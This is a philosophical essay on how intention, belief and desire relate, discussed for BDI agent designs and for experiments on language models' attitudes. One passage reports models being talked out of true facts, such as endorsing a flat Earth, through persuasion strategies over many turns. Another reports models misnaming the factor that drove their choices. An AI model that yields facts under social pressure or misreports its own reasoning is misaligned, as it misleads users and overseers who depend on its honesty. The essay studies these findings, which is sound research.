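Other philosophers think intentions are a kind of belief. David Velleman's early view was that an intention is an expectation that tends to fulfil itself because the person wants it to come true. Kieran Setiya holds that an intention is a belief about what one is doing or going to do, and that this belief can itself guide and motivate the action. Marušić and Schwenkler argue in *Intending is Believing* that to intend to do something is simply to believe, on the basis of practical reasoning, that one will do it. These views explain why people announce their intentions by saying "I'm going to", and why it sounds odd to say "I intend to go to the concert, but I may not go."

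Bratman's bookshop example is a problem for the view that intending to do something requires believing you will do it. He plans to stop at a bookshop on his way home, but he knows he is absent-minded on his bicycle, so he doesn't believe that he will. A defender of the view can say that he intends only to try, or that intending to do something makes a person more confident of doing it without always producing full belief.

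Sinhababu replies to the second suggestion with a far-fetched counterexample to the claim that intending to do something must raise one's confidence that one is doing it. Bridget often bounces in her chair without meaning to. A wizard has convinced her that if she ever intends to bounce, she will stop moving and only seem to bounce. Then a demon arrives that eats anyone who isn't bouncing. Bridget starts to bounce intentionally, which makes her less confident that she is bouncing.

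Velleman's view also has to explain why only some expectations motivate people. A man who expects to trip over a step isn't motivated to trip, even though tripping would fulfil the expectation.

In *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, Clark proposes a middle position, on which nobody can intend to do something without believing that he will do it, but the belief isn't part of the intention. A programmer could copy this by storing beliefs and intentions separately and adding an intention only if a matching prediction is added to the beliefs. If Clark is right, intention requires belief even though they are different states, so storing them separately doesn't show that either could exist without the other.

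### Writing the links as rules

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque worked out an exact theory in 1990 that has only two basic attitudes, belief and goal. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, define intention by way of a *persistent goal*. An agent has a persistent goal that p if:

- she has the goal that p will be true later;
- she believes that p isn't true yet;
- she will keep the goal at least until she believes either that p is true or that it never will be.

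An agent then intends an action if she has a persistent goal of believing that she is about to do it and immediately doing it. The belief requirement excludes doing it by accident. This definition makes intention depend on belief at every stage, since only a change of belief can release the agent from her goal. A looser version also lets her drop the goal if she believes that some further condition holds, for instance that her reason for it has gone.

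The theory describes attitudes by means of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. An agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds that she thinks might be the actual one, and her goals are whatever is true in all the worlds she has chosen to aim for. Cohen and Levesque require that she aim only for worlds that she thinks might be actual. This rule, called realism, has an awkward consequence:

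BEL(p) → GOAL(p)

Anything she believes is also one of her goals, including that the earth is round.

Suppose a woman has the goal of getting a tooth filled and believes that fillings always hurt. In Cohen and Levesque's theory, the pain is also one of her goals, because every world she aims for contains both the filling and the pain. They can still deny that she *intends* the pain, because she would drop that goal if she came to believe that the filling wouldn't hurt. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) objected that this works only if she might stop believing that fillings hurt. If she always believes it, they argued, the theory can't distinguish intending the filling from intending the pain.

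In Rao and Georgeff's own theory, intention is a third basic attitude. They picture each world as a tree whose branches are the choices open to the agent. Removing the branches she doesn't want turns a world she believes possible into one she aims for, and removing more branches leaves one she is committed to. Their main rule, strong realism, requires her to aim for a pruned version of each world she believes possible. It also allows her to aim for worlds that aren't pruned versions of any she believes possible.

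These extra worlds solve the problem of the pain. Suppose the patient thinks only one world is possible, with a branch on which she stays at home and a branch on which she has the filling and it hurts. One of the worlds she aims for contains only the branch with the painful filling. Another is a world with a painless filling, which she doesn't believe possible. She gets the filling in both worlds but suffers pain in only one, so the filling is a goal and the pain is not. The same method lets her intend the filling without intending the pain. She still believes that the filling will hurt, so she can plan to take a strong painkiller.

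Adding the extra world gives the right answer but doesn't explain it. The patient doesn't intend the pain because her plan doesn't need it, and she wouldn't seek it if the filling turned out to be painless. Rao and Georgeff's logic allows an agent like her, but it also allows one who has no extra world and intends the pain.

A further rule, weak realism, requires only that goals not contradict beliefs. The table compares the three rules.

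| | Rule | What it means for the patient |
|---|---|---|
| **Realism** | BEL(p) → GOAL(p) | If she aims for the filling and believes it will hurt, she also aims for the pain. |
| **Strong realism** | GOAL(p is an option) → BEL(p is an option) | She can aim to have the filling as an option only if she believes it is one. |
| **Weak realism** | GOAL(p) → not BEL(not p) | She can aim for the filling as long as she doesn't believe that she won't get it. |

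Each rule is a possible link between desire and belief, but a designer has to choose which to adopt. The logic provides no evidence that real desires obey any of them. The logic also can't describe a creature that believes things but wants nothing, because Rao and Georgeff's rules make every logical truth one of the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions. A Weather Watcher with no hopes would still have the goal, and the intention, that it either rain or not rain.

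Rao and Georgeff also described three strategies for keeping an intention. A blindly committed agent keeps it until she believes she has achieved it. A single-minded agent also drops it if she stops believing it is possible, and an open-minded agent drops it if it is no longer her goal. These strategies can affect what the agent believes. Under strong realism and a similar rule for intentions, anyone who intends to have a filling must also have it as a goal and believe it is an option. So a blindly committed patient has to keep believing she can get the filling until she believes she has had it, even if no dentist is available.

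### One turn of the loop

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned Bratman's theory into an outline for a program. The program's plans limit how many options it has to evaluate, because it normally filters out those that conflict with its plans. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani describes the design's four stores: beliefs, desires, intentions arranged in plans, and a library of all the plans available to the program.

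Cariani describes someone who has booked a train and a hotel to see a Broadway musical. A favourite singer then announces a concert near Washington. If a program of this kind were in that person's position, one turn of its loop might go as follows.

| Step | What the program does | Stores it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Update | It records the announcement. | Beliefs |
| Find options | It looks for ways to complete its plan, such as a restaurant near the theatre, and lists the concert as a new opportunity. | Beliefs, intentions, plan library |
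| Filter | It marks the concert for removal because it can't attend both events. | Beliefs, intentions |
| Override | A quick check shows that the singer is a favourite, so the concert stays on the list. | Beliefs, desires |
| Deliberate | It compares the evenings by how much it wants each and how likely each is to go well. | Beliefs, desires, intentions |
| Revise | It chooses the concert and plans to cancel the hotel. | Beliefs, intentions, plan library |
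| Act | It cancels the hotel and records that it has done so. | Beliefs, intentions |

The override has to be a rough check, because a program that assessed every excluded option thoroughly would lose the benefit of filtering. Cariani suggests that the program reconsider when a conflicting option is valuable enough in some respect that takes almost no computation to assess.

If its store of desires were emptied, the program could still record announcements and carry out existing plans, but it would have no basis for choosing between the musical and the concert. Without beliefs, it couldn't tell which options were available or which conflicted. Without intentions, it could still compare every option afresh at each moment and take the best one. Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette noted that if deliberation is extremely simple, a separate filter may be redundant. A program with unlimited computing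 power might therefore manage without Bratman's kind of intention, but people need it because they can't work everything out again at each step.

Only the belief update uses a single store. A program that performed only this step would resemble the Weather Watcher without hopes. An atomist could call its records beliefs, but a holist would say that the program merely stores records.

### What entitles a store to its label

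Georgeff, Lansky and Schoppers (1987) report in *Reasoning and Planning In Dynamic Domains* that they ran a mobile robot whose beliefs, desires and intentions were explicitly represented, so that its reasoning system could manipulate them. Whether a store holds beliefs or desires depends on its direction of fit. Observations change the belief store, whereas the planner looks for ways to change the world to match the desire store. The names don't matter, because a programmer could swap the words "belief" and "desire" throughout a robot's code and it would move exactly as before.

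Storing beliefs, desires and intentions separately therefore doesn't show that the attitudes are independent, just as a company's separate ledgers for sales and purchases don't show that there could be selling without buying. A separate intention store also doesn't show that human intentions are anything more than beliefs and desires. Cariani thinks this hardly matters to an engineer, who has enough reason to treat intentions separately if they have a different function in the program.

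The states in a BDI program may also be linked in too few ways to justify calling them beliefs, desires and intentions. Bridewell (2022), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, points out that knowing a person's plans lets us predict which objects and events will matter to that person, but that this may not work for a BDI program. Human intentions also direct attention. Bridewell describes a driver so intent on changing the radio station that he misses his exit, despite a clear sign and directions from the navigation system. A program could store the goal "change the station" without any similar effect on its attention. By Lewis's standard, such a program might still fit enough of everyday psychology to count as having intentions, but people could infer less from the word than they expect.

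The labels are harder to justify in programs built on language models. The coding agents that produced a shooting game in 2026 repeatedly planned, coded and tested, much as in the BDI loop, and an engineer could give such an agent three text files called "beliefs", "desires" and "intentions". In an older BDI program, the code determines which steps use which store. A language model can read all three files together, and it may treat a sentence in the "desires" file as a fact rather than a goal. The engineer would have to test for this, for example by moving a sentence from one file to another and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes in the right way.

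### The neglected desires

Kevin Magill and Yasemin Erden argued in *Autonomy and desire in machines and cognitive agent systems* (2011) that researchers rely on the concept of desire to build increasingly autonomous agents but pay too little attention to what desire is. They returned to the subject in a 2012 journal article with the same title. Their criticism applies well to Rao and Georgeff's logic, whose GOAL operator covers only desires that are consistent with one another and that the agent has chosen and believes she can achieve. The operator therefore leaves out a dieter's competing desires to lose weight and to eat ice cream, and anyone's wish that the past had been different.

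An engineer can answer that she never meant "desire" in the full sense. Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe beliefs, desires and intentions as the information, motivation and deliberation of a system, and propose using them in software for tasks such as managing air traffic. Such software can work without a theory of what desire is. But an engineer who gives this answer can't then cite the contents of the desire store as evidence that her program wants something in any richer sense.

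She could also try to model desire in more detail. Wassel and Thomason, in *Towards a formalization of the formation and practicalization of goals*, agree that researchers have concentrated on how agents achieve goals and have said little about how agents acquire them. They represent motives as rules that hold unless a stronger motive overrides them. Hunger, for instance, makes eating desirable, but a wish to lose weight may override it. A simple robot might recharge only when its battery falls below half. A robot with a motive to recharge that grows stronger as its battery runs down might also stop at a nearby charger at 90% if it had nothing more important to do.

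In Wassel and Thomason's main example, a traveller unpacks at a hotel and finds he has forgotten his toothpaste. He normally brushes his teeth at bedtime and knows he needs toothpaste for this, so he wants some. He doesn't know where to buy it, so he also wants to know where there is a drugstore. Both new desires depend on his beliefs about what he needs, and would disappear if he found the toothpaste in his bag. His basic desire to brush his teeth comes from habit and doesn't depend on those beliefs, so even in this model only some desires depend on beliefs about means.

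The model can't yet handle every conflict. A dieter who wants cheesecake as much as he wants to keep to his diet might sensibly order a lighter dessert, but under the rules he can satisfy only one of the two desires. Wassel and Thomason leave this problem open. Their rules also describe what motives lead an agent to do, not how it feels to have them, so they fit theories that treat desire as a disposition to act better than theories that tie it to pleasure.

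## Experiments on whether language models' attitudes fit together

An engineer who writes a BDI program gives it separate stores for beliefs and desires, but a language model has no such stores. It turns each word, or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers called activations, changes these numbers in a series of layers, and then gives every possible next word a probability. Developers train it first to predict text and then to produce answers that people rate highly. To find out whether a model believes or wants anything, researchers have to look for attitudes in its activations or its behaviour. They usually check whether the possible attitudes they find fit together as a person's would. Most of their experiments compare beliefs with beliefs, preferences with preferences, or either with behaviour, so they provide less evidence about whether belief requires desire.

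### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain why they look inside the model. Bets can reveal what a person believes, but a model can't collect its winnings, and nobody knows whether it would want them. On the other hand, researchers can read and alter every number in a model, which they can't do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein propose that an internal state is belief-like to the extent that it meets four standards:

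- **Accuracy.** The state marks sentences as true or false, and is mostly right on subjects where the model ought to know the answer.
- **Coherence.** The marks fit together. A model that marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence shouldn't change its mark.
- **Uniformity.** The model marks truth in the same way whether the subject is cities or numbers.
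- **Use.** The model relies on the marks, along with other information, to produce its output.

Coherence is the standard that most directly tests one belief against another. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that accuracy resembles Davidson's principle of charity. They describe uniformity as a practical requirement. A model that represented truth differently for each subject might still track it, but researchers would struggle to read those representations.

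Testing whether a model uses a belief involves desire too, because an experimenter who doesn't know what the model aims to do can't predict how changing the belief will change the output. More true beliefs would help a model deceive as well as tell the truth. But Herrmann and Levinstein don't require the model to have desires, so a system could meet their standards for belief-like states without wanting anything. They say that true beliefs should explain a model's skilful performance even if it has no desires.

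### Probes and the word "not"

Researchers often look for these marks with a probe, a small program that takes a model's activations as input, but not the sentence that produced them. They train the probe on activations from sentences labelled true or false, then test it on activations from new sentences. This is somewhat like using a brain scan to guess whether someone agrees with what she has just heard.

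In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on sentences without negations, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", and the probes did very well on similar sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein showed that the probes weren't detecting truth by testing them on negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though they had let the probes train on other negated sentences.

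Burns and colleagues had tried a method that relied on coherence instead of labels. For example, a coherent thinker's probabilities that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even and that it is odd should add up to one, even though nobody knows which is true. Herrmann and Levinstein found that this method also failed when they rephrased sentences with negations. They explained that many properties besides truth are coherent, such as being believed by most Westerners. Labels don't solve this problem, because researchers can label only sentences whose truth is settled, and people already accept most of those.

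Later experiments gave better results. Marks and Tegmark looked for a "truth direction", a line through the space of activations with true sentences towards one end and false ones towards the other. They also pushed activations along this line while a model judged whether a statement was true, to see whether its answers changed. Such changes are evidence that the model uses the direction. In some models, however, the direction differed between affirmative and negative statements about cities. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) describe an explanation proposed by Bürger and colleagues, in which models have two such directions. One tracks truth in general and carries over to new topics, while the other is sensitive to whether a sentence is affirmative or negative. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences could easily confuse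 the two.

Friedman and Duede report that this later work seems to overcome many of the early problems, but that researchers still disagree about whether models have beliefs. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examine models' internal representations and dispositions to act. According to Friedman and Duede, Goldstein and Levinstein find the recent evidence on use unclear.

Comparing a model's answers about a sentence and its negation tests only the smallest group of beliefs that ought to fit together. A harder test would be to train a model to give a false answer, such as that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, and then ask it about related matters. If the model had acquired a belief, its answers about where Spain's government sits should change too. If only the one answer changed, the model would be more like Mrs T, who could repeat that McKinley was assassinated but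 could draw no conclusions from it.

### Arguing a model out of what it knows

Herrmann and Levinstein left open how stable a model's beliefs should be over time. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested how stable models' beliefs are within single conversations. They call a belief core if giving it up would force a person to revise much else. Being certain of a belief doesn't make it core, since someone can be certain of a trivial fact that nothing else depends on.

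The researchers tried to persuade models of five false statements: that 2 + 2 = 5, that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landing was fake, that evolution is false and that Barcelona is the capital of Spain. In the main comparison, each conversation had 20 turns, and the user tried a different strategy in each turn. The strategies included appealing to friendship, questioning whether a model can know anything, exploiting the model's earlier concessions and criticising its way of arguing. None offered evidence for the false statement. The researchers counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the false statement or suspended judgement. They ran every conversation five times and recorded a failure at a given turn if the model gave way in at least one run.

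All eight models available in October 2025 eventually gave way, typically within three to eight turns. Their eight successors from February 2026, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, were harder to persuade. Some resisted the appeals to friendship that had worked before, but Sokol and colleagues still got every model to give way. The newer models tended to concede that their confidence was only a product of their training, apply this to the fact in question, and then withdraw it.

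Sokol and colleagues conclude that the five facts didn't function as core beliefs under these conditions. People normally go on believing that the Earth is round even when they can't answer a sceptic. But the researchers didn't put people through the same conversations or check whether models give up trivial facts even more easily. They also counted a single lapse in five runs as a failure, so the results show that models can give way but don't measure how often.

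The models had accepted a premise that seemed to conflict with a fact, and they restored consistency by dropping the fact, whereas most people would have dropped the premise. This is a failure of stability rather than simple incoherence, and it could happen to a thinker who took consistency very seriously but was as willing to give up familiar facts as any other belief.

In one earlier conversation, GPT-4o accepted that the Earth is flat, then described horizons as boundaries and the sun as a lamp circling over a vast room. The change spread to related claims, as it should if the model had changed its mind, but a novelist imagining a flat Earth would write in much the same way. The researchers excluded openly hypothetical answers, but they acknowledge that a model might play along without saying so. A DeepSeek model seems quite likely to have done this when a user asked it to "be vulnerable"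 and it replied that there was "nothing left to hide behind".

### Do a model's preferences fit together?

Preferences should also fit together. They should be transitive, so someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water should prefer tea to water. If a model's choices follow such rules, researchers can summarise them with a utility function. In 2025 Mazeika and colleagues applied utility theory to AI systems and wrote of their "emergent value systems".

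*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) lists several results that are harder to reconcile with a single set of values. Rozen and colleagues found that whether a model's values appear consistent depends strongly on how researchers elicit them. Gu and colleagues found that models' stated preferences differ substantially from those their choices reveal. A utility function may therefore describe how a model answers one kind of question without describing anything it wants in general. The non-uniqueness theorems show that even perfectly consistent choices would not determine what a model wants without assumptions about what it believes.

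Freedman and Toni avoided part of this problem by giving the models the relevant facts. In one set of tasks, a model chose between two drugs, each rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety, durability and how well patients would adhere to it. Each drug was better than the other in at least one respect. Other tasks involved public policies and software. They tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning.

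They fitted a simple formula to each model's answers to 400 problems and used it to predict the answers to 100 new ones. If p is the probability of choosing drug A, then:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃ + b₄d₄

Each d is the number of steps by which A is better than B on one quality, and each b is the weight that quality seems to have in the model's choices. Suppose b₀ is zero, efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and safety has a weight of 0.5. If A is one step better than B on efficacy, two steps worse on safety and otherwise equal, the right-hand side is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so the model should choose A about 62% of the time.

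Across all the models and the three main themes, the formula predicted 80.4% of the choices in the new problems. A rule that weighted every quality equally was 11% less accurate. When the researchers replaced durability with the symmetry of the packaging, the models almost never named symmetry as their reason.

Freedman and Toni also swapped which option came first, as Suppes recommended for the apple and the pear, changed the order of the qualities, and repeated each question. Two answers to the same underlying problem agreed only about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The weights therefore describe tendencies, not fixed rankings. But the same tendencies recur in new cases, which is some evidence that preferences over these qualities fit together.

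### When the stated reason is wrong

The models also had to name the quality that mattered most to each choice. In 61.0% of cases, they named the one that the formula identified. The match rate was 85.2% for GPT-5-mini with extended reasoning on the policy problems, but only 36.8% for GPT-5-nano without it on the software problems. Reasoning raised the rate for three of the four models in every theme and lowered it for Ministral.

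Some of the disagreement arose because two qualities mattered almost equally. In the quarter of cases where the formula's top two qualities were closest, the models named a different quality from the formula 42.0% of the time, compared with 11.0% in the quarter where they were furthest apart. To test whether the formula or the models better identified the quality that affected the choice, the researchers deleted information from the problem in 314 cases of disagreement. Deleting the quality that the formula identified changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the quality that the model had named.

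A model that explains its choices wrongly may still have preferences, even though its account of them is unreliable. People can also be wrong about why they chose something, and attitude holism doesn't require anyone to have accurate beliefs about their own desires. Freedman and Toni call what they found "superficial belief", following a view on which having a belief means showing stable patterns in outward behaviour. But the weight that a model gives to safety looks at least as much like a desire as a belief.

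Some of models' reports about themselves depend on the internal states they describe. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers inserted the activations for a known concept into a model and asked what it noticed. Sometimes the model detected the insertion and named the concept correctly. Still, an engineer shouldn't treat her agent's logged explanation of why it rewrote the parser as conclusive.

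Models' words and actions can also change together. Friedman and Duede describe an experiment by Geng and colleagues, who asked models questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics and then gave them a related choice, such as between single-use and reusable utensils. After the models had read about or debated the issue, both their stated opinions and their choices shifted significantly. Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use requires this connection between belief and action, although an actor who switched roles would also change both what he said and what he did.

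### Planning to end on "rabbit"

Belief and preference have received more attention than intention. In an interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast (*#26 Iwan Williams*), the philosopher Iwan Williams discusses his paper on whether language models have anything like intentions. He compares two sorts of internal state with five marks of intention, and draws on Bratman for the marks that concern commitment and planning.

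His first candidate is the function vector, which Eric Todd and colleagues discovered. If a prompt reads "rich, poor, young, old, up", many models continue with "down". The researchers extracted a set of activations that seemed to represent the task of finding opposites. When they inserted these activations into a model processing only the word "common", the model produced "rare". In *Chatting with Bots* (2024), Williams and Tim Bayne had already suggested that such states might guide action somewhat as intentions do.

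Williams's other candidate comes from 2025 research at Anthropic. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the company's model Claude wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The researchers found that a representation of "rabbit" was active before Claude wrote any of that line. They call it an output feature because it promotes a particular output instead of describing the input. It made Claude more likely to end the line with "rabbit" and influenced the words leading up to it.

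The table gives Williams's assessment.

| Mark of intention | Function vectors | Planned output features |
|---|---|---|
| **Directive function:** the state serves to bring something about | Some evidence, with doubts about how training produced the state and what it does before the model starts writing | Some evidence, with the same doubts |
| **Distality:** it can concern the future | Fairly strong, over short distances | Fairly strong, over short distances |
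| **Abstraction:** it can leave details open | Fairly strong | Fairly strong |
| **Commitment:** it settles a question and rules out rivals | Weak | Weak |
| **Planning:** it shapes other intentions | Little evidence, since the research didn't examine this | Strongest evidence |

The distances are very short by human standards. Friedman and Duede mention evidence of influence at least ten tokens ahead, whereas people can plan years ahead. Some of the evidence for abstraction has also weakened. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice questions and found that they had almost nothing in common. A person's intention to give the opposite of a word shouldn't depend on the format of the question. But Opiełka and colleagues also found other states that were more stable across formats,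 which they call concept vectors.

For Williams, the clearest difference from human intention is in commitment. Other possible endings, such as "habit", were active at the same time as "rabbit", and all of them influenced the line. The model gives each possible word a probability, and a random draw determines which one appears. In ten runs, it might write "rabbit" seven times and something else the other three. But someone who intends to spend a holiday in Denmark doesn't also intend to spend it in Thailand.

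Friedman and Duede reply that people often keep a Plan B. Someone who plans to visit Denmark might book a refundable hotel there so that she can still go to Thailand, and so her backup plan affects how she carries out her first one. This shows that an intention can coexist with active alternatives. But she has settled on Denmark for now, and it isn't clear that the model has settled on anything. It looks more like Bratman's video game player, who wants to hit each of his two targets but intends to hit neither. The model might intend to finish with a rhyme without intending to finish with "rabbit".

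Neither candidate shows that an intention could exist without beliefs. Researchers can move the function vector for opposites into a new context, but it turns "common" into "rare" only because the model already associates the two words. In a model that had never learned any opposites, the same vector would presumably do nothing useful, and it would be hard to say that it still represented the task.

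### Believing something or only accepting it

Friedman and Duede object to probes more generally, using Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it, which means treating it as settled for some practical purpose. An engineer may believe that a backup file is intact but work on the assumption that it is damaged, because losing the data would be a disaster. Acceptances affect what people do, apply to many subjects and have to be fairly consistent, so a state that met Herrmann and Levinstein's standards could be a belief or an acceptance. A probe that detects whether a model treats a sentence as true can't distinguish between the two.

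Beliefs should change with the evidence but stay much the same across contexts, while acceptances can also vary with what is at stake. Friedman and Duede therefore propose varying the evidence and the stakes and observing what the model does. The table applies their proposal to a coding agent that treats a backup file as intact.

| Change | If the agent believes the file is intact | If it only accepts this |
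|---|---|---|
| The evidence is the same, but this is now the only copy | It should still judge the file intact, though it may take precautions | It may stop treating the file as intact |
| The stakes are the same, but a check finds an error | It should change its judgement | It may carry on, if that still suits the task |
| The same file comes up in a different task | It should make the same judgement | It may treat the file differently |

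They also want severe tests, which a system would almost certainly fail if it lacked the feature being tested. Asking an agent once whether the file is intact isn't a severe test, since it could answer "yes" for many reasons. Researchers could also vary the wording of the request, the tools available and how much of the earlier conversation the model can use.

These tests would be an improvement, but they have the same difficulty as the experiments on rats. Raising the stakes makes no difference to an agent that doesn't care whether the data survives, so the test for belief assumes something like a desire. Precautions are as ambiguous as Bea's umbrella, since an agent may make a second copy of a file because it doubts the first or only because more is at stake. To tell which, the experimenter would need a measure of the agent's confidence that doesn't rely on how it acts, and a probe might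 provide one. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) use both methods to study goals in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, which examines the behaviour and internal representations of an agent that moves through a grid.

Friedman and Duede think researchers can answer many practical questions from behaviour without deciding whether models have attitudes, though they don't reject probes. They are often right, since a developer who learns that long debates change a model's behaviour can limit the debates, whatever the model believes. But this approach doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether the engineer's description of her agent is literally correct.

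### Three explanations of incoherence

Suppose a model calls the Earth round in four conversations and flat in a fifth. It may have no beliefs about the Earth and merely produce text that suits each conversation. Herrmann and Levinstein think it would be much less useful to talk about a model's beliefs if no internal state met their standards. But a few inconsistencies are weak evidence that a model has no beliefs. A speaker in Jessica's satirical dialogue *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* points out that the beliefs people report also depend on how researchers ask for them. The case that a model has no attitudes would be stronger if inconsistencies were so common that ascribing attitudes to it no longer helped to predict anything. Freedman and Toni's success in predicting choices counts against that, at least for preferences in simple decisions.

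The model's beliefs might instead be fragmented, so that some information guides it in one context and not in another. Similarly, a man may be unable to recite the code for his front door and still enter it correctly every evening. If the model's beliefs are fragmented, its inconsistencies should follow a pattern, with similar contexts producing similar answers. Fragmentation also complicates Friedman and Duede's test, as they recognise, because a fragmented belief varies with context and so can look like an acceptance.

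A third possibility is that the answers belong to different subjects. If each conversation has its own subject, contradictory answers about the Earth in two conversations are no more incoherent than a disagreement between two people. This wouldn't explain a reversal within one conversation, unless the model had also switched characters. Conversations like those that Sokol and colleagues ran are therefore more informative about coherence than comparisons between separate chats, but only once someone has settled which entity is supposed to hold the attitudes.

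Attitude holism is compatible with all three explanations. A holist can accept that a mind is fragmented if each fragment has enough beliefs and desires to support one another, as in Hurley's islands of practical rationality. To refute holism, researchers would have to find a fragment, or a whole model, that has beliefs but no desires. They can't do that by checking beliefs only against other beliefs.

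## Arguments that a machine has all of these attitudes or none

Some philosophers try to settle whether a machine has attitudes by arguing from one attitude to the next. Suppose that nothing can answer a question without intending to. Someone who is sure that a chatbot answers questions will conclude that it has intentions, while someone who is sure that it has no intentions will conclude that it doesn't really answer questions. But their shared premise implies only that the probability that the chatbot answers questions can't be higher than the probability that it has intentions. A person who puts the first at 90% and the second at 20% has to lower the first, raise the second or do both, and the premise is compatible with any of these.

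### From one answer to a whole mind

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) start from what they think anyone can observe about OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. When people ask it what the capital of France is, it understands the question and tells them. If it credits a book to the wrong philosopher and a user corrects it, it acknowledges the mistake. Cappelen and Dever then add seven links between mental states to argue that ChatGPT also has intentions and other mental states.

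| If something… | then it… | In the case of Paris |
|---|---|---|
| understands questions in English | knows what English words mean and how they combine | ChatGPT knows what "capital" means |
| reliably gives correct answers to varied questions on a topic | knows things about the topic | It knows that Paris is the capital |
| knows something | believes it | It believes that Paris is the capital |
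| answers questions | performs actions, because speech acts are actions | Telling the user is something it does |
| performs actions | has intentions that guide them | It intends to tell the user |
| has intentions | has the goal of carrying them out | Its goal is that the user gets an answer |
| can choose actions to reach goals, and answers to questions | can reason about what to do and what is true | It can work out what to say |

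Desire isn't on the list, but Cappelen and Dever infer it from belief and action. If beliefs and desires are the states that together produce action, a system that has beliefs and acts presumably has desires too. They conclude that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent, a claim they call the Whole Hog Thesis.

They stress that the links are evidential and needn't be constitutive. Actions are strong evidence of intentions, whether or not an action could occur without one. Even a philosopher who thinks a creature with only one mental state is possible can accept the argument, as long as he agrees that we are unlikely to meet such a creature.

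The argument depends heavily on its opening observation, which Cappelen and Dever defend by arguing that people are extremely good at telling things that have minds from things that don't. They would put the success rate well above 99%, since hardly anyone thinks a refrigerator has a mind, and even ELIZA fooled people only briefly. But these are mostly easy cases. Until recently, almost everything that could hold a conversation was a human being, so the rule "whatever converses has a mind" would have been just as accurate, and its accuracy is little evidence that it would hold for a new kind of thing that converses. Cappelen and Dever consider a similar worry in a note, and reply that people also ascribe minds to fictional creatures that look nothing like us.

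Cappelen and Dever also discuss Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do sums by stamping his hoof. He was responding to small changes in his trainer's posture, and they accept that he couldn't add. Yet his audiences would have said that they had watched him answer. Cappelen and Dever think language models differ from Hans because the models respond flexibly to fine details across a huge range of subjects. That is a good reason to take models more seriously than Hans, but it depends on more than watching them answer.

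The word "answer" also has a weak sense and a strong one. In the weak sense, a pocket calculator answers 56 when someone keys in 7 × 8. Nobody doubts that ChatGPT answers questions in this sense, but that doesn't imply that it acts or has intentions. In the strong sense, answering is performing a speech act, which does imply more about actions and intentions, but a sceptic will deny that anyone has observed ChatGPT doing that. Cappelen and Dever argue in one chapter that people who say ChatGPT understands questions are speaking neither loosely nor in pretence. They may be right, but those people could mean the claim literally and still be mistaken about ChatGPT.

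### Three opponents

Cappelen and Dever distinguish three ways to resist the argument that models answer questions and therefore have other mental states, such as knowledge and plans. Reductionists deny that models understand or answer anything. Atomists accept that models answer questions but deny that any further mental state follows. Humanists accept that answering questions is linked to these other states but say that models are too unlike people to have them. They may then conclude that models don't answer questions, or they may say that the links usually hold but fail for models.

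Their atomist, whom they call Adam, makes a bolder claim than the atomists discussed so far. He asks Claude for the capital of Spain and agrees that it has answered "Madrid", but denies that it knows Madrid is the capital. They object that teachers give tests because correct answers are evidence of knowledge. Adam must either reject this evidence in general, which would make it hard to find out what anybody knows, or give a reason for rejecting it only for machines. His view also makes Claude's success look like a fluke, whereas someone who thinks Claude knows geography will expect it to get the next question right too.

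This is a good reply to someone who rejects every inference from answers, but a more careful atomist could accept that Claude knows and believes that Madrid is the capital of Spain without accepting that it has goals. The answer "Madrid" is a reason to expect correct answers about other capitals, but a much weaker reason to expect Claude to pursue anything when nobody is asking it questions. The second inference can be wrong even for people, since the patients with auto-activation deficit could answer questions but did almost nothing unprompted.

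### No intentions, so no answers

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue in the opposite direction. In their example, Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window," believing it is the flying kind. Everybody else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would judge that she said something false, so the meaning of "bat" depends on her intention and not on what her listeners would naturally take her to mean. The same goes for whom "she" refers to in a story, or how tall a boy has to be to count as "quite tall".

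They then extend the point to all language. Marks on a page could belong to any number of possible languages, so a speaker has to connect her words with the conventions of a particular one. She needn't do this consciously. Sita has separate concepts for the animal and the equipment, and it is enough that one of them leads her to speak.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models lack even these implicit intentions. A model receives text as numbered pieces called tokens, which needn't correspond to words, and "bat" gets the same number whatever it means. Training rewards the model only for predicting tokens. The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and it gets no indication of which kind of data it has been given. They conclude that a model's output has no more meaning than an ant's trail that happens to look like an English sentence. Readers can still learn from the output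 by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it, which gives it what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call ersatz meaning. If they are right, ChatGPT has never told anyone the capital of France, and Cappelen and Dever's argument fails at its first step.

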